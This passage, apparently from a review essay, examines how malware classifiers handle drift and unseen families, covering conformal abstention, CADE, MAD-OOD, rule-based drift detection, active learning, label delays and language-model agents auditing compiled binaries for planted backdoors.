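| One held-back set | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Ten held-back sets, majority vote | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

The system set aside about 26 apps a day on average, roughly a fifth of the total, and the share rose from year to year. Barbero and colleagues compare this figure with an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day. The load looks manageable mainly because their collection contains only about 140 apps a day.

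Withheld malware no longer counts as missed, so a system can have an F1 of 0.95 on accepted files without having caught nearly all malware. With the first two calibration methods, F1 on the withheld files was zero, which means that the classifier would have missed all the withheld malware. Barbero and colleagues conclude that it would have mislabelled every withheld file, but F1 doesn't show this because it ignores harmless files correctly labelled harmless. If the classifier had labelled every withheld file harmless, F1 would be zero whether 10% or 90% of them really were.

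The advantage of p-values over the classifier's own probabilities is puzzling. In a further test on Windows files, p-values did better even though the nonconformity measure was just the classifier's output probability with its sign adjusted. Any threshold on such a p-value matches some threshold on the probability, so the p-value contains no extra information. The search probably found better thresholds for p-values. Probabilities tend to bunch together near 0 and 1, where a random search can easily miss the useful values, whereas p-values spread those values out.

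### Distance from every cluster

A file can lie far from the boundary and also far from everything in the training data. Under the boundary-based score it fits its label very well. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, measure distance from the training classes instead. Their system uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a file's features into a short vector and reconstructs the features from it. Training also includes a *contrastive* loss, which pulls files of the same class together and pushes other files apart. In a common form, two files whose vectors lie a distance d apart add this to the loss:

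- d², if they belong to the same class
- max(0, m − d)², if they belong to different classes

The constant m sets how far apart the classes should be. If m is 10, two files at a distance of 3 add 9 if they share a class and 49 if they don't. Two files from different classes add nothing once they are at least 10 apart.

After training, each class should form a cluster. CADE measures a new file's distance from the centre of each cluster and compares it with the usual distances for that cluster's own files. If a family's files mostly lie between 1.5 and 2.5 from their centre, a file at 6 is too far away, but one at 2.6 is not. CADE flags a file only if it is too far from every cluster.

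This approach can catch files that a boundary-based score accepts. Its weakness is that the autoencoder is separate from the classifier, so CADE may flag files that the classifier labels correctly, or accept files whose differences from the training data mislead the classifier but barely move the vector.

CADE is designed for previously unseen families, and its tests hold out whole classes. The Android test treats one family in the Drebin collection as unseen. According to the supplement to *CADE*, the test used only features that occurred in the training data, which left between 5,055 and 7,296 features, depending on the family held out. This is realistic, since a deployed system cannot represent a feature that nobody has recorded yet. The task was to sort malware into families, so the test can show whether CADE detects a new family among known malware, but not how many new harmless apps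 it would send to the analysts.

### Newer detectors and truly unseen families

*MAD-OOD* (Ige, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2025) also measures a file's distance from the centre of each known family. It expresses this distance as a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the average, and treats a file as familiar if its z-score for at least one family lies between −1 and +1. A second network combines this result with an ordinary classifier's prediction and an image of the file's bytes. The paper reports a ROC AUC of up to 0.911 on unseen families.

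The paper doesn't support that claim well. According to its abstract, the method needs no OOD data during training, but according to the description of the experiment, the training and validation sets included sample OOD files. If those samples came from the test families, the families were not unseen. The tables are also inconsistent. For one dataset, 0.940 appears as a false positive rate in one table and as a true positive rate in another. ROC AUC for known families ranges from 0.993 down to 0.006, and a value of 0.006 would mean that the score ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. The cut-off is also strict. If z-scores follow a bell curve, 32% of a family's own files fall outside −1 to +1, and the system will flag them unless they fit another family.

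*Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (Jurečková and Jureček, 2026) looks for change in a whole malware family at once. An algorithm learns readable rules that describe the family, such as "feature 3 equals 72 and feature 1 is at least 48", then learns a new set from newer files. The distance between the two sets is the share of files on which they disagree, so disagreement on 30 of 200 files gives a distance of 0.15. A distance above a threshold signals drift, and an analyst can read the rules to see what changed.

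The method was 92.08% accurate over 480 trials with six families, but none of the families was new. It relies on another system to assign each file to a known family first. Jurečková and Jureček made the "evolved" files with a program that alters malware until a particular classifier misses it, and kept only the successful ones. They set each threshold halfway between the average distance within the original family and the average distance to the altered files, so the threshold depends on examples of the change it is supposed to detect. Real malware developers may make different and smaller changes.

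### Familiar-looking malware and unfamiliar software

All these methods except the rule-based one assess files one at a time, and they detect poor fit or unfamiliarity rather than malice. They are OOD detectors in the broad sense, and they make two kinds of mistake. No threshold can eliminate both.

New malware may look like known software. A malicious file-synchronisation tool with the same features as a harmless one will lie deep on the harmless side of the boundary, close to the harmless cluster. Its p-value will be high and its distance from the cluster ordinary, so the system will accept the wrong label without warning. A similar problem is why the family-sorting system flagged so few vobfus files as new.

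New harmless software, such as the first release of a large application, may fit both classes badly. With a lower threshold, the classifier rejects fewer of these programs but also accepts more unfamiliar malware.

The second mistake creates a lot of work for analysts at scale. Jordaney cites a report that the antivirus company McAfee had to analyse a million files a day. If a system sets aside 1% of them, analysts receive 10,000 files a day. A team that can label 80 a day would need 125 days to work through one day's files, and could keep up only if the system set aside no more than one file in 12,500. At one hour per file, labelling all 10,000 would occupy 1,250 analysts on eight-hour days. An hour may be optimistic, because Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* (2026) reports that confirming a verdict can take a trained analyst from hours to weeks.

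Few of those 10,000 files may be worth reviewing. Suppose 500 of the million files belong to new malware families and the system sets aside 60% of those 500. The analysts then find 300 such files among 10,000, or one in 33, and never see the other 200. A p-value threshold of 0.05 would be worse, since the system could withhold up to 50,000 files a day even if nothing had changed since calibration.

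Abstention is more practical when the next step takes little effort. In an example from Barbero and colleagues, a website looking for fake accounts can ask doubtful users to solve a CAPTCHA and demand proof of identity only from those it is confident are fake. A security company can similarly run doubtful files in a sandbox before an analyst looks at them. Barbero and colleagues also recommend treating a rising share of files without a verdict as a sign that the classifier needs retraining, which doesn't require a verdict on any single file.

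### When to retrain, and on which files

Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, tested whether a signal of this kind can replace a fixed schedule. They divided Android malware into batches by date, clustered neighbouring batches together, and computed the *silhouette coefficient* of each file:

S = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the file's average distance from the rest of its cluster, and b is its average distance from the nearest other cluster. With a = 2 and b = 5, S is 0.6. A large change in the average S from one pair of batches to the next suggests drift. Retraining only at those points gave accuracy generally within 1% of regular retraining and far above that of a model that was never updated, while saving computing time through fewer rounds of training. Choosing when to retrain needs no labels, but each retraining still needs them. The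 signal also tracks change within known families, so the test doesn't show whether it would detect a new family.

Labels are usually scarce, so in *active learning* the system chooses which new files analysts should label. Engineers add those files to the training set and retrain the classifier. Files that the classifier already labels correctly add little. Labelling fifty near-copies of one program adds little more than labelling one, even if the classifier's predictions for all of them are uncertain.

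*Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) combines active learning with a contrastive loss. Its method measures uncertainty by how similar a new app is to training apps, on the grounds that this is more reliable under drift than other measures. Compared with the best earlier active-learning method, it reduced the share of malware missed from 14% to 9% and the false positive rate from 0.86% to 0.48%, and its results were steadier over seven years.

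To turn these rates into a benefit per label, one has to assume a workload. Take a month with 10,000 malicious and 90,000 harmless apps, and suppose that analysts label 200 apps under either method:

| | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Malware missed | 1,400 | 900 |
| False alarms | 774 | 432 |
| Total errors | 2,174 | 1,332 |

The new method makes 842 fewer errors than another active-learning method with the same number of labels, or about four fewer per label. The gain over no labelling could be much larger. The reduction in errors combines the effects of a new training method and a new way of choosing files.

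*Continual Drift Detection and Adaptation for Cybersecurity Applications*, in the 2025 proceedings of *Advanced Data Mining and Applications*, describes a later system that reduced the share of missed attacks from 26% to 11% on an Android dataset and a network dataset. This reduction is three times the earlier system's in percentage points, but the miss rate was much higher to begin with and remained higher afterwards. The two systems were tested on different datasets, so it is impossible to say which chooses labels better.

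Active learning can also miss new malware families. If a classifier labels a new family harmless with high confidence, a method that selects uncertain files won't select that family, and the analysts won't learn of the mistake. Labelling a small random sample as well would eventually reveal a large family, but a rare one could go unnoticed for a long time.

### Waiting for reliable labels

Retraining works best with correct, recent labels, but the two requirements conflict. Joyce and colleagues waited at least 90 days for antivirus verdicts to settle. A team that did the same could train its July model only on files from early April or before. A malware family that appeared in May and disappeared in July would be missing from the training data the whole time it was active.

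Delays in labelling weaken some of the encouraging results on retraining. The monthly updates of Chen, Zhang and colleagues relied on labels from the three months just before each test. With a 90-day wait, none of those labels would have been ready. Analysts can label files sooner by examining them, but they can examine only a few, which is another reason to choose those files carefully.

A detector can avoid the wait for labels by training on its own predictions, as DroidEvolver does. In a two-year test by Barbero and colleagues, this kept its performance stable, though mediocre, until the last four months. Performance then deteriorated because wrong predictions had become training labels, which led to more wrong predictions. DroidEvolver checks for unfamiliar apps to keep doubtful predictions out of this process, but in every test period the check rejected more correct predictions than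 it kept.

### Agents that read program code

A language model can examine a program without having been trained on examples from the same family. With the right tools, it can translate machine code into something closer to readable source code, follow what the program does, and judge whether the behaviour makes sense. In principle, it could recognise a new malware family by what the program does, even if the file's statistics resemble those of harmless software.

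The software company Quesma built a benchmark called BinaryAudit to test this ability. *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* (2026) reports the results for 26 models on 33 tasks. Quesma's engineers added *backdoors*, hidden ways for an attacker to get in, to open-source network programs. One backdoor made a web server run any command that arrived in an undocumented part of a request. The models received the compiled program and reverse-engineering tools such as Ghidra, but not the source code. In most tasks, they had to give the address of the function that contained the backdoor.

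Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found the backdoor 49% of the time, though Gemini also flagged 17% of clean programs. GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% with no false positives at its highest effort setting, but only 9% at its ordinary one. The amount of computation therefore mattered as much as the choice of model. Quesma says in its own article, which HackerNoon republished, that most models had high false positive rates and that the approach was not ready for production. It adds that a skilled person could have found these backdoors relatively easily.

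A false positive rate of 17% is far too high for screening. If one program in a thousand had a backdoor, only about one alarm in 350 would be correct. The false positive rate of zero is more promising but uncertain because the benchmark is small. Even if all 33 tasks had used different clean programs, zero false alarms would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 9%. The best score rose from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026, so newer agents may do considerably better.

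Because Quesma's engineers made the backdoors, the models can't have seen samples of a matching malware family. This is evidence that agents need such samples less than ordinary detectors do. However, the original programs are public, and a model may have learned their source code in training. It could then find the backdoor partly by detecting code that isn't in the original, which would not work for a program whose source had never been published.

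On one day in October 2025, VirusTotal (2025) tested its own language-model system, Code Insight, on 9,981 real-world programs for Apple computers that the service had never received before. Given only the programs themselves, without antivirus results, Code Insight flagged 164. More than 70 antivirus engines together flagged 67, of which 30 were false positives by Microsoft's engine. At least 97 of Code Insight's alarms were therefore on files that no engine had flagged. The counts alone don't show how many of those files were malicious, and a file that is new to VirusTotal may still belong to an old malware family.

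A more direct test would use malware families that appeared after a model's training data ended, together with equally new harmless programs. If the agent caught these families as often as older ones of similar difficulty, at the same false positive rate, one could conclude that its detection doesn't depend on having seen a family before. Neither Quesma's benchmark nor VirusTotal's test includes this comparison.

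For now, agents are also too slow to examine every file. Help Net Security describes a demonstration in which a group of agents spent 46 minutes on one fairly small sample without serious defences. At that speed, examining a million files a day would require about 32,000 such groups running around the clock, and the 10,000 files in the earlier example would require about 320. Someone would still have to check the agents' conclusions. The same article mentions a study in which security professionals with generative AI did no better than beginners without it, and had trouble catching the tool's mistakes.
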